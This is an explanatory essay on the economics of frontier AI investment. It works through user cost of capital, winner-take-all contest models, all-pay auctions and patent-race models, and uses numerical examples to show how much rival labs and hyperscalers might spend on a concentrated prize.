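# Modelling frontier AI investment when most of the payoff goes to one winner

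## Investment for gradual revenue and investment for a single prize

Frontier AI investment is what companies spend to build and run the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Much of it is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Hyperscalers, the companies that own very large data centres, do most of the building. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the models that run in those data centres. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes the lab xAI) at up to $828 billion for 2026.

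In the standard economic account, a firm keeps investing in long-lived assets until the last dollar only just earns back its cost. This suits a business where a little more capacity brings in a little more revenue, but AI may not work that way. Companies may be competing for a prize, with one firm ending up with most of the value (a winner-take-most market) or all of it (winner-take-all). Or revenue may stay modest until models cross some threshold of ability, and then jump. Either possibility changes how much firms spend and how early they spend it.

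### Discounting and the yearly cost of capital

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return. If investors require a return of r a year, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/(1 + r) now, and a dollar due in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)². If r is 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today. The net present value (NPV) of a project is the sum of its expected receipts minus its costs, each discounted in this way.

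In *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, Jorgenson (1967) based the theory of business investment on one objective, maximizing the firm's present value. Economists of the time had proposed others, such as maximizing the average rate of return. Jorgenson argued that only maximizing present value fits owners who want the best stream of consumption their money can buy.

A machine lasts, so its purchase price is not what a year's use of it costs. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, a teaching note, derives the yearly cost from a comparison. An investor can leave money in the bank at rate r, or buy a machine at price P, rent it out for a year and then sell it. Over the year the machine loses a fraction δ of its value to depreciation, and the market price of such machines may also change, by ΔP. If neither choice beats the other, then

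rP = rent − δP + ΔP, and so rent = (r + δ)P − ΔP.

Economists call this rent the user cost of capital. A firm that owns its machines bears the same cost through forgone returns and lost value. When machine prices are stable, the annual user cost of each dollar of capital is r + δ, the required return plus depreciation. Falling prices can add substantially to this cost for computing hardware. With a required return of 10% and depreciation of 20%, $100 of chips costs $30 a year to hold at stable prices. If the price of equivalent new chips falls by 10% a year, the cost rises to $40.

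### The marginal rule, with an example

Suppose a firm spends one more dollar on capital today. Next year the dollar brings in some extra revenue after running costs, its marginal product, and leaves 1 − δ of capital that the firm can sell or go on using. The dollar is worth spending as long as

(marginal product + 1 − δ) / (1 + r) ≥ 1.

The firm takes its best opportunities first, so the marginal product falls as capital grows. Building stops where the two sides are equal, which rearranges to

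expected marginal product = r + δ.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) derives the same condition and uses it to infer from capex how productive firms expect AI to become. The condition uses an expected value because a firm has to commit its money before it knows how productive the capital will be. The last dollar invested has an NPV of zero, though the project as a whole may be very profitable.

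A hypothetical cloud company with K billion dollars of capital earns 6√K billion dollars of revenue a year after running costs. This revenue curve is concave, meaning each extra billion of capital adds less revenue than the one before. The required return is 10% a year and depreciation is 20%, so the user cost is 30 cents a year per dollar of capital.

| Capital | Revenue a year | User cost a year | Profit a year |
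|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 42 | 14.7 | 27.3 |
| 81 | 54 | 24.3 | 29.7 |
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 121 | 66 | 36.3 | 29.7 |
| 225 | 90 | 67.5 | 22.5 |

The marginal product of this curve is 3/√K, which equals 0.30 at K = 100. At that point, the average dollar of capital earns 60 cents a year while the last dollar earns 30 cents, so a high average return does not show that the firm should build more.

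The rule sets the company's stock of capital, and capex is the change in that stock plus the replacement of what wears out. With a stock of $100 billion, the company spends $20 billion a year on replacement alone. If revenue rises by 10% at every level of capital, the best stock becomes $121 billion. A company that gets there in a single year spends 21 + 20 = $41 billion on capex, about double what it spent before. The year after, capex drops back to roughly $24 billion. Since a 10% rise in revenue can have this effect, a sudden doubling of capex is weak evidence of a race.

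How fast the firm closes the gap is a separate and long-disputed question. Trygve Haavelmo objected, in a passage that Jorgenson quotes, that economists cannot work out the pace of investment from the amount of capital firms want, because the same shortfall could produce slow spending or an unlimited burst, depending on how fast firms react. Jorgenson responded by treating the firm as already on its best path and adjusting continuously. Wachter and Wachter instead add a cost of changing the capital stock, which spreads a surge in investment over several years.

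### Changing one assumption at a time

With a second cloud company, industry revenue is still 6√K, but K is now the two firms' combined capital, and customers divide their spending in proportion to what each firm has built. Each firm's revenue therefore depends, in a mild way, on its standing relative to its rival. A firm that builds now gains some new business and takes some from its competitor, and it has no reason to treat the two differently.

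Each firm's best choice depends on the other's, so the solution has to be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Here each firm holds $112.5 billion. Its last dollar earns 30 cents, exactly the user cost, but only 20 cents of that is new revenue for the industry. The other 10 cents is taken from the rival. Together the firms hold $225 billion and earn a profit of $22.5 billion, whereas holding $100 billion would maximise their joint profit at $30 billion. By that benchmark, which leaves out whatever customers gain from the extra capacity, they over-invest. If one firm alone cut back to $50 billion, its profit would fall from $11.25 billion to about $8.5 billion, while its rival's would rise to about $19 billion.

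So each firm still follows the marginal rule, but the return it counts includes transfers from its competitors. *The AI investment race*, a 2026 Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul, applies this logic to the AI boom. In the paper, firms compete for a few dominant positions and over-commit resources.

A threshold makes investment all-or-nothing. Suppose a single company's customers pay nothing until its capital reaches $200 billion, then pay $90 billion a year, with no reward for building further. The marginal product is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the firm must compare total revenue with total cost. Holding $200 billion of capital costs $60 billion a year, so it builds the full amount. It would still do so if it expected $61 billion of revenue, but would build nothing if it expected $59 billion. On the smooth curve, the same 3% cut in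 expected revenue would reduce capital by about 6%.

Payoffs that rise at an increasing rate can have much the same effect without a strict threshold. In the model in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026), returns increase exponentially with the skill of a firm's AI model, and for a wide range of specifications firms invest as much as their budgets allow. The investment does not pay off afterwards for most firms.

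The derivation of the marginal rule also assumed that the firm could sell its remaining capital after a year, which is often not possible. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. Another steel company could buy the plant, but it too would have little use for it if demand for steel had collapsed. Data centres full of AI chips are probably in a similar position.

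Irreversible spending, which a firm cannot recover, makes waiting valuable. Pindyck gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today; next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate the factory is worth $1,100, so building now has an NPV of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an NPV of $386. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now passes the textbook test of a positive NPV. Building now would use up an option worth $386, so the true cost is $1,186, more than the factory is worth. If the factory cost less than $642, the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

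Irreversibility thus raises the expected return a firm requires before it commits to a project, provided the firm can wait. Pindyck makes an exception for a firm that expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the point to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. In that model, a near winner-take-all prize reduces the value of waiting.

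The date of the payoff may also be uncertain. Modellers describe this with a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard rate for a catastrophe, and converts a hazard of 1% a month for a year into a probability of about 11%. The probability is less than 12% because each later month's 1% applies only if the event has not already happened.

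The event can equally be a breakthrough that pays V. Call the hazard rate h and the value today of waiting for the breakthrough W. Investors who hold this claim require a yearly return of rW, and what they get is the chance h of swapping W for V. Setting rW = h(V − W) gives

W = hV / (r + h).

With a prize of $100 billion and a required return of 10%, a hazard of 10% a year makes the claim worth $50 billion. Doubling the hazard to 20% raises it to about $67 billion, and doubling again raises it to $80 billion. Research spending now brings the expected date of the prize forward instead of increasing a stream of revenue, and the firm stops spending when the last dollar raises W by a dollar. For a firm without rivals, the whole gain comes from receiving the prize sooner. If r were zero, W would equal V at any positive hazard rate, and the firm would have no reason to hurry. A rival gives it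 another reason, because a firm that arrives late may get nothing.

### A concentrated prize is not the same as a jump

The expected payoff from investment can rise smoothly even when only one competitor wins, though people often conflate a single prize with a sudden jump in payoff. In a raffle with one winner, each extra ticket raises the buyer's expected winnings by a small, predictable amount. Similarly, in Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and a formula converts their arrival dates into chances of winning, so a lab that arrives slightly earlier has a slightly better chance. The marginal rule still works, with extra revenue replaced by the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the prize.

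A payoff can also jump without one firm taking anything from another. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the productivity of the AI sector occasionally multiplies by a factor they put at about 2.7. In the one-company example, with its square-root curve, that would raise the revenue from any given stock of capital by a factor of about 1.64. If the company thinks such a boom has a 50% chance of arriving next year, its expected marginal product is 32% higher at every level of capital, and it should hold about $175 billion instead of $100 billion. The marginal rule still works here because it fails only when the company's own spending causes the jump, as with the $200 billion threshold.

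The difference matters for interpreting real investment figures, because in both stories companies build far more than current revenue would justify. The stories differ in what would happen without competition. If the two rival cloud companies merged, their capital would fall from $225 billion to $100 billion. The lone company waiting for a boom has no rival to merge with, so its $175 billion is not over-investment when judged by joint profit. A contest can have both features if the slightest lead takes everything.

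### Who invests, and for what

Hyperscalers come closest to investing for gradual revenue. They rent out computing power, and they can do well without knowing which lab will win because a data centre that one lab no longer wants can serve another lab or an ordinary business. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that cloud revenue was growing rapidly at Google and Microsoft, and that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

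A frontier lab has less to fall back on. If customers move to the best model, or if the best model speeds up work on its successor, the lab in second place may have spent nearly as much for a small part of the revenue. The two kinds of firm overlap, though. Alphabet owns both a cloud business and Google DeepMind, and Fortune (2026), reporting on a BIS warning, described hyperscalers that take equity stakes in labs. Such a company may be building for both rental income and the prize, and its total capex doesn't show how much is for each.

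Chip makers sell to all the contestants, so they profit whoever wins. They may also keep more of the value than the labs do. *Three theses on AI value capture*, from Silicon Continent, argues that the supply of advanced chips is a concentrated bottleneck and will probably remain one, while labs will struggle to profit from what their models learn in use wherever customers keep control of their own data. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, find solid earnings among the leading chip suppliers and more fragile valuations among private model developers.

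Lenders get only their interest and principal if the borrower wins, and may get much less if it loses, so they gain little from the chance of a payoff much larger than the debt. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that hyperscalers are borrowing more, which makes lenders more important. The BIS warned of a sudden pullback in financing after disappointing returns. Such a pullback could halt construction even at firms whose managers still believed in the prize.

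## How much rivals spend when only the winner is paid

Suppose three equal firms compete for a $3 trillion prize. The winner gets all of it, and the other two cannot recover what they spent. How much each firm should spend depends on how strongly spending affects its chance of winning. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that converts the rivals' spending into their probabilities of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the most widely used one in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which rivals spend money to win a political favour.

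### The Tullock contest

In a contest with N firms, firm i spends xᵢ and wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / Σⱼ xⱼʳ,

where the sum runs over all the firms, including i. The exponent r is unrelated to the required return of the previous section. Here it measures how decisive spending is. If r is 0, every firm has the same chance whatever it spends. If r is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket. As r rises, a small lead in spending brings a larger lead in the odds.

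Spending means everything a firm puts into the contest, discounted to today, minus whatever it could recover by selling or renting out its assets afterwards. Firms choose their spending simultaneously and only once, so the model has no dates, unlike patent-race models in which discovery comes at a random time.

Each firm maximises its expected profit, pᵢV − xᵢ, where V is the prize. Differentiating the formula shows that one more dollar raises the chance of winning by r·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/xᵢ. The firm stops when that gain, multiplied by V, is worth exactly one dollar, so

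xᵢ = rV·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

In a contest among N equal firms, each wins with probability 1/N, so by the marginal rule each spends r(N − 1)V/N², for a total of r(N − 1)V/N. Corchón derives the same expressions in *The theory of contests*. Dividing the total by V gives the rent dissipation, which is the rivals' combined spending as a share of the prize.

These formulas hold only up to a limit. Each firm's expected profit is V[N − r(N − 1)]/N², which turns negative once r exceeds N/(N − 1), and a firm would then rather spend nothing. With three firms the limit is 1.5. For the $3 trillion prize:

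| r | Chance of winning if a firm spends twice as much as each rival | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | $0.33 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.67 trillion |
| 1 | 50% | $0.67 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
| 1.5 | 59% | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | zero |

So the same prize can lead rivals to spend, in total, a third of its value or all of it. In frontier AI, r would be low if the winner mostly needed a lucky research idea, and high if more computing power reliably produced a better model.

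The prize is fixed, so everything a firm gains from an extra dollar comes out of its rivals' expected winnings. If all three firms cut their spending by 90%, each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning. Judged by joint profit, then, nearly all the spending is over-investment. Less of it is wasted when the contest also produces something useful. Corchón distinguishes fights over a monopoly, which a planner would stop, from research contests, which a planner might subsidise. If the prize grows with the contestants' combined effort, firms spend more, but not all of the extra is waste.

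Skaperdas gave Tullock's formula a theoretical basis by proving that it follows from a short list of conditions: spending more improves a contestant's chance of winning, the same rule applies to all contestants, only the ratios between their spending matter, and one contestant's withdrawal doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Corchón considers the last condition debatable and gives the example of a three-team sports league in which one team's withdrawal raises another's chance of the title from 50% to 100%. An AI lab's exit could also favour one rival over another, for example if most of its staff and customers went to the same place.

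When rivals spend more, a firm's best response can be to spend less. With r = 1, a firm whose rivals together spend Y does best to spend √(VY) − Y. In the example, the two rivals spend a total of $1.33 trillion and the firm spends $0.67 trillion. If the rivals raised their total to $2 trillion, the firm should cut its own spending to about $0.45 trillion, and if they reached $3 trillion, it should drop out. The firm should respond to an increase by spending more only while its rivals' combined spending is below $0.75 trillion. Three equal firms already at equilibrium therefore wouldn't follow each other's increases, contrary to the usual picture of an AI race. They might still raise their budgets together if they all learned that the prize was larger than they had thought.

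As more firms compete, total spending rises but each firm spends less. With r = 1, two firms spend $1.5 trillion in total, or $0.75 trillion each, while six firms spend $2.5 trillion, or about $0.42 trillion each. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds the same dissipation rate, (N − 1)/N, in a special case of a quite different model, in which candidates take costly actions to show that they are the best.

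### When the top spender is certain to win

At r = 2, the formula gives spending of $1.33 trillion for each of the three firms, or $4 trillion in all. Each firm would lose a third of a trillion dollars on average, so this cannot be an equilibrium. As r rises without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the prize and everyone pays their own bid.

An all-pay auction has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which each firm picks a definite amount. Suppose all three firms spend $1 trillion each, which gives them equal chances of winning and an expected profit of zero. A firm that adds $1 billion wins outright and makes a profit of almost $2 trillion. Ties at any lower level fail for the same reason, and ties at much higher levels lose so much money that each firm would rather bid nothing. If one firm is clearly ahead, the others should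 save their money by bidding nothing. The leader should then cut its own bid to almost nothing, which lets a rival profitably overtake it.

Firms instead have to randomise their bids. With two firms, each is equally likely to bid any amount between zero and the value of the prize, V, which is $3 trillion. A bid of x beats the rival with probability x/V, so its expected winnings are x, the same as its cost. Every bid therefore breaks even on average, and neither firm can do better by changing its strategy. With three firms, each bids less than x with probability √(x/V), so the chance that both rivals bid less than x is again x/V. The average bid is $1 trillion, so expected total spending equals the prize.

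Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out every equilibrium of this game. With three or more equal firms, there are infinitely many. In some, one firm stays out altogether, while in others it either stays out or bids above some minimum. For example, it might have a 50% chance of staying out and otherwise bid at least $0.75 trillion. In every equilibrium, total expected spending equals the prize and each firm's expected profit is zero.

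This model can describe managers who don't choose their spending at random, as long as rivals can't predict how much a company will spend, perhaps because they don't know how much it can borrow. The expected total is the same $3 trillion as at r = 1.5, but the actual total varies widely. In the symmetric three-firm equilibrium, half of all bids are below $0.75 trillion, but the three bids add up to more than the prize about 48% of the time. So when an industry has spent more than the prize was worth, its companies may not have made a mistake when they chose their bids.

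### What keeps spending below the prize

Full dissipation depends on the firms valuing the prize equally. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used differences in how rivals value the prize to explain why few take part in political contests and why those who do spend little compared with what is at stake. Suppose winning is worth $3 trillion to one AI company, $2 trillion to a second, and $1.5 trillion to a third. The first values it most because it has a large cloud business that can exploit the win. In the all-pay auction, the third company stays out. The strongest never needs to bid above $2 trillion, since nobody else would, and it spends $1 trillion on average. The second bids nothing a third of the time and averages $0.67 trillion. Average total spending drops to $1.67 trillion, and the strongest company expects a profit of $1 trillion. Baye and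 colleagues show that if the two weaker companies were exactly equal, expected spending would be highest when only one of them competed.

Differences in cost have less effect in the Tullock contest. With r = 1, a firm that pays 50% more than each of two equal rivals for the same progress still competes and has a 14% chance of winning, while total spending falls from $2 trillion to about $1.84 trillion. If it pays twice as much, it doesn't meet Corchón's condition for taking part and drops out, and the other two spend $1.5 trillion between them.

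Limited budgets also hold spending down, though not always. If none of the three equal firms can raise more than $0.4 trillion, each spends that much in the Tullock contest with r = 1, for a total of $1.2 trillion. In the all-pay auction, a common cap of $0.8 trillion makes behaviour predictable again, because all three firms bid the cap and none can go higher to break the tie. The total is then $2.4 trillion. However, *Comparing all pay auctions under complete information* cites a proof by Che and Gale that a cap may increase total bids when firms are unequal. In the example of unequal firms, a cap of $0.95 trillion raises the total from $1.67 trillion to $1.9 trillion. Both of the stronger firms bid the cap, because the leader can no longer outbid the second firm, which therefore stops holding back.

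Firms spend less when the losers also earn something, because less depends on winning. If the winner gets $1.8 trillion of the $3 trillion market and each loser keeps $0.6 trillion, only the $1.2 trillion difference depends on winning. With r = 1, the three firms then spend $0.8 trillion in total, instead of the $2 trillion they would spend if the winner took the whole market. Whether the market is winner-take-all or winner-take-most can therefore matter more than its size. Rungcharoenkitkul's BIS model of the AI boom is a winner-take-most model, since it has a few dominant positions.

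Sharing a prize can sometimes produce more effort than giving it all to the winner. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies contests in which a contestant must also meet a minimum standard to be paid. If luck is usually moderate, as in a normal distribution, giving everything to the winner produces the most effort. If luck has heavy tails, so that a few results are extraordinarily good, the same money produces more effort when it is split equally among everyone who passes. This is roughly because an enormous stroke of luck usually decides first place regardless of spending, while a little more effort can still make the difference between passing and failing. On this account, a market that rewarded every lab with a good enough model might encourage more spending than one that rewarded only the lab with the best model.

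Rising costs can also reduce total spending. Suppose that doubling a lab's progress takes four times the money, because chips, power and skilled researchers become scarcer. If chances of winning are proportional to progress, they are then proportional to the square root of spending. This is the case r = 0.5, and the total is $1 trillion instead of $2 trillion. In an all-pay auction between equal firms, the same cost curve doesn't change the total, since whoever spends more still wins. Convex costs also make no difference to the total in Frankel and Kartik's signalling model, where harder tests lead to lower signals but the contestants use up the same fraction of the prize.

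### Many rounds and repeated attempts

AI companies compete over successive generations of models, so they can react to who is ahead. With two firms, the same $3 trillion prize and r = 1, a single round would lead them to spend $1.5 trillion together. Suppose instead that the prize goes to the first firm to win two rounds. If the score reaches 1–1, the last round is an ordinary contest for the whole prize, from which each firm expects a profit of $0.75 trillion. At 1–0, the leader is competing for the $2.25 trillion difference between the full prize and that expected profit, while the laggard is competing for only $0.75 trillion. Each firm spends about $0.49 trillion on the first round. In the second, the leader spends about $0.42 trillion and the laggard about $0.14 trillion. Over the whole contest, they spend $1.92 trillion together on average.

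Adding rounds has raised total spending, but spending still falls short of the full value of the prize because the firm that falls behind gets discouraged. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove that this shortfall occurs in every such contest that can be decided by some finite sequence of wins. In the best-of-many series and the tug-of-war, where a firm must get a certain number of wins ahead, the shortfall persists even as the required number of wins grows without limit. Both of these common formats count past wins without regard to their order, so an early lead keeps its value and the other side eventually gives up.

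Spending can come arbitrarily close to the value of the prize if leads don't last. Deng and colleagues show that this happens if and only if the leader stays motivated and the other side always has a good enough chance of reversing the lead. Their simplest example is a contest that a firm wins by taking some large number of rounds in a row, so that one defeat wipes out its progress. Contrary to a common intuition about AI, if leads compounded because each model helped its owner build the next one, rivals would tend to lose heart and spend less once one lab was clearly ahead. If any lab could take the lead with its next release, they would all keep spending.

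Research can also resemble a search, in which a lab pays for one attempt after another and decides when a result is good enough to enter. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses a contest in which N players draw results of random quality at a cost c each, without seeing the others' results, and the best submission wins a prize W. If attempts are unlimited, each player stops at the first result in the top fraction Nc/W of all possible results. With three labs, a $3 trillion prize and attempts that cost $50 billion each, each lab accepts only a result in the top 5%. That takes an average of 20 attempts and $1 trillion per lab, so on average the three labs together again spend the entire prize.

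Labs in this contest don't randomise their bids as they would in the all-pay auction, because luck in the draws already makes the outcome uncertain. The result holds for any distribution of quality, whether great discoveries are common or very rare, but it changes when attempts are limited. If each lab has time for only four, together they can spend at most $0.6 trillion, and they keep some of the prize as profit. When attempts are limited and cheap, one more rival makes every lab hold out for a better result, whereas with unlimited attempts it makes them settle for less.

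When lower ranks also receive prizes in Ozdenoren and Erkurt's contest, only the average prize and the prize for last place affect behaviour. Splitting the $3 trillion into $2 trillion for first place and $1 trillion for second therefore does not reduce spending, as long as the last firm gets nothing. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI labs tuning model architectures as a similar case, but the match is not exact because a lab's earnings also depend on how good its model is, and more than one lab can profit.

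### A contest model of the race to AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, applied contest theory to AGI. They call their model an all-pay contest because losers pay too, but the top spender is not certain to win. A team's chance of success is a·x/(b + X), where x is its own spending, X is total spending by all teams, a is the highest chance its technology allows, and b reflects how hard the research is. The model is unusual in that a team without rivals can still fail, and in that each team maximises its chance of winning, as long as it expects to break even.

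If a unit of effort costs one dollar, a team at least breaks even when aV/(b + X) is at least 1, so it can afford to take part only while total spending X is at most aV − b. If one team has a = 0.6, another has a = 0.5, and both have b = $0.3 trillion, their limits for a $3 trillion prize are $1.5 trillion and $1.2 trillion. The stronger team races alone because it raises total spending to $1.5 trillion, where the other would lose money. It has a 50% chance of winning, and otherwise nobody wins.

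If the stronger team maximised profit instead, it would spend less, and the weaker team would enter and spend up to its own limit. The stronger team would then spend about $0.25 trillion and its rival $0.95 trillion, leaving the stronger team with only a 10% chance of winning.

Naudé and Dimitri also considered a second prize for a useful but not dominant system. In their model, this raises spending because it adds to the money on offer instead of dividing a fixed sum. A tax on the winner lowers spending. A 20% tax would reduce the stronger team's limit from $1.5 trillion to $1.14 trillion.

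Naudé and Dimitri used the result that only the most competitive teams take part to predict that the number of contestants was "unlikely ever to be very large". They estimated that there were about half a dozen serious contenders in 2018, and pointed to machine learning patents, where Amazon, IBM and Google led. Their forecast of the number has held up fairly well. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, followed by Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers. But patents were a poor guide to which companies would lead. Of the three patent leaders, only Google is now among the top three developers, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021.

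The small number of competitors is only weak evidence for the model. Under a strict reading of the model, unequal teams race each other only if the strongest cares about profit, and several clearly unequal companies are now spending heavily. Other contest models also predict few entrants. In Corchón's version with free entry, equal firms join until the expected profit falls to what they could earn elsewhere. With r = 1, each of N firms expects a profit of V/N². If every firm could make $100 billion in some other business, five would compete for the $3 trillion prize and a sixth would stay out.

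### Can a large enough prize justify any spending?

In equilibrium, rivals' combined expected spending cannot exceed the prize, because any firm can spend nothing and lose nothing, so no firm expects a loss. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) proved this for two players, and the same reasoning covers any number (their R is the exponent r). The paper corrected an error of Tullock's, whose formula seemed to allow rivals to spend more than the prize in total. That error gave some encouragement to the idea, which people often argue for, that AGI would be worth so much that no sum spent on reaching it first could be irrational.

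Spending can be irrational well below that ceiling. With r = 0.5, each of the three firms spends $0.33 trillion. If one firm alone tripled its spending to $1 trillion, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 46%. Its expected profit would fall from $0.67 trillion to $0.39 trillion, because the extra spending would exceed the gain in expected winnings.

A larger prize raises spending in proportion, at least until the firms run out of money. If the prize were $30 trillion, each firm would want to spend $3.3 trillion. If none could raise more than $1 trillion, each would do best to spend all it could raise. In that case, the popular argument is right that spending depends on how much firms can raise, not on the value of winning. But V has to be an expected value, so a 10% chance that a $30 trillion prize exists at all is worth $3 trillion, which brings the best budget back to $0.33 trillion.

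Treating the prize as infinite does not fix the argument, because any budget with some chance of winning, whether a thousand dollars or a trillion, would then have an infinite expected value. We could no longer use expected value to choose between budgets.

People sometimes spend more than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Millner and Pratt, pairs of players competing for $8 spent an average of 56% of the prize when r was 1, compared with a predicted 50%. When r was 3, they spent 84%. Tullock's formula would have given 150%, so Baye and colleagues counted this result as support for their correction. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites other experiments in which players often bid above the equilibrium level, and sometimes above the value of the prize.

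Overconfidence is one possible reason, though it can raise or lower spending. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models players who overestimate how much their own effort achieves. When r is 1, a firm that believes its chance of winning is p spends V·p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. If all three firms in the example believed they had a 50% chance, they would spend $2.25 trillion in total instead of $2 trillion. If each were 80% sure of winning, they would spend only $1.44 trillion. With more firms, total spending can exceed the value of the prize. Six firms that each believed they had a 50% chance would together spend $4.5 trillion on a prize worth $3 trillion.

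## How a race to be first sets the pace of spending

In the contests described so far, a firm chooses how much to spend but has no influence on when the contest ends. Around 1980, economists built models of patent races in which a firm that spends more is likely to make a discovery sooner, and only the first firm to make it collects the prize. The prize could be a legal patent, or it could be the profits of the first company to build AGI, if its rivals got no share of them.

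Each firm makes the discovery at a random time, with a hazard rate h(x) that rises with its spending x, but with diminishing returns. If the firms' discovery times are independent, their hazard rates add up. Three labs, each with a hazard rate of 10% a year, have a combined rate of 30% a year, so the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, and each lab has a one-in-three chance of making it.

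### Paying up front or paying until someone wins

A lone firm waiting for a breakthrough worth V holds a claim worth W = hV/(r + h), where r is once more the discount rate. A rival adds the risk of losing the claim altogether. If the rivals' combined hazard is H, the return that investors require must equal the chance of swapping W for V, minus the chance of losing W:

rW = h(xᵢ)(V − W) − HW, and so W = h(xᵢ)V / (r + Σh),

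where Σh is the combined hazard of all the firms, including firm i. What the claim costs depends on when the firm pays. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each firm commit its whole budget at the start, which makes its expected profit

h(xᵢ)V / (r + Σh) − xᵢ.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, treated xᵢ as a yearly rate of spending that the firm pays until somebody wins. The yearly cost then comes off the yearly expected gain, and expected profit is

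(h(xᵢ)V − xᵢ) / (r + Σh).

Each firm takes its rivals' spending as given and stops where another dollar adds nothing to its expected profit. Differentiating Loury's expression gives

h′(xᵢ) · V(r + H) / (r + Σh)² = 1,

where h′ is the extra hazard that one more dollar buys. The condition for Lee and Wilde's expression simplifies to

h′(xᵢ) · (V − π) = 1,

where π is the firm's own expected profit from staying in the race. Winning replaces π with V, so V − π is what the firm gains by winning now instead of carrying on.

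In Lee and Wilde's model, a new rival lowers π, which makes winning now more valuable relative to carrying on, so the firm spends faster. In Loury's model, a new rival makes the firm's investment less likely to earn anything but doesn't change its cost, so the firm usually spends less. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, traced the disagreement to this difference in costs. Lee and Wilde's firm pays as it goes and can stop once it has lost, so a rival reduces its expected costs as well as its expected winnings.

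### One, two and three firms

Suppose h(x) = a√x, so that doubling the hazard takes four times the money. The prize is $3 trillion and the discount rate is 10% a year. Spending x is a single sum in Loury's model and a yearly rate in Lee and Wilde's, so a has to differ between them. With money in trillions of dollars, setting a at 0.163 for Loury's model and 0.316 for Lee and Wilde's gives a lone firm an expected wait of ten years in both.

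| Firms | Paid up front: spending per firm | Paid up front: expected wait | Paid until someone wins: yearly spending per firm | Paid until someone wins: expected total per firm, discounted | Paid until someone wins: expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $375 billion | 10 years | $100 billion | $500 billion | 10 years |
| 2 | $330 billion | 5.3 years | $139 billion | $415 billion | 4.2 years |
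| 3 | $273 billion | 3.9 years | $162 billion | $336 billion | 2.6 years |

In both models, discovery comes sooner when more firms compete. When firms pay up front, going from one firm to three cuts each firm's budget by 27%, but the three together still have a higher hazard of discovery than one firm alone. When they pay as they go, each firm spends 62% more per year but expects to spend less in total, because the race is shorter. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, warned against calling the two results opposites, since one concerns a lump sum and the other a rate. Likewise, AI companies' annual capex could rise as rivals join even if each company expects to spend less over the whole race.

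Loury's result that another rival lowers each firm's spending is certain only for races that already have two firms. The first rival may make a lone firm spend more, because going slowly could then lose it the prize instead of only delaying it. With the square-root curve, this happens when the lone firm's hazard would be more than about 1.6 times the discount rate, which at a 10% discount rate means an expected wait of less than about six years. If a were high enough for a lone firm to expect discovery in 3.3 years, it would spend $281 billion. Two firms would spend $369 billion each, and three would spend $316 billion each. So if AGI is close, a first rival could raise a monopolist's spending even when firms must commit that spending in advance.

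Loury's race becomes a Tullock contest if the discount rate r is zero, because expected profit is then V·h(xᵢ)/Σh − xᵢ. The square-root curve corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, and with that exponent three firms spend $333 billion each. Discounting lowers this to the $273 billion in the table because the winner has to wait for the prize.

In Loury's model, the three firms invest more than would maximise their joint profit. To maximise it, each would spend $117 billion instead of $273 billion, and the expected wait would be six years instead of 3.9. The public might still prefer the faster race, because V leaves out whatever customers gain from having the discovery two years earlier.

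Loury found that if anyone can enter, too many firms do, even when the prize V includes the full social value. When research is inefficient below some minimum scale, firms end up too small in models where they pay up front and too large in models where they pay as they go. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 model resembles Loury's but assumes that each firm ignores its own effect on the combined hazard. Vickers notes that firms then choose the efficient size.

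### Data centres and rented computing power

The cost of a data centre resembles the cost in Loury's model. The owner pays for the building, the power supply and the chips before anyone knows who will win, and has still spent the money if a rival wins. The match is only partial, because the owner risks only the part of the cost that it couldn't recover by renting the data centre to somebody else. In a long race, the owner also has to decide whether to spend more each time the chips need replacing.

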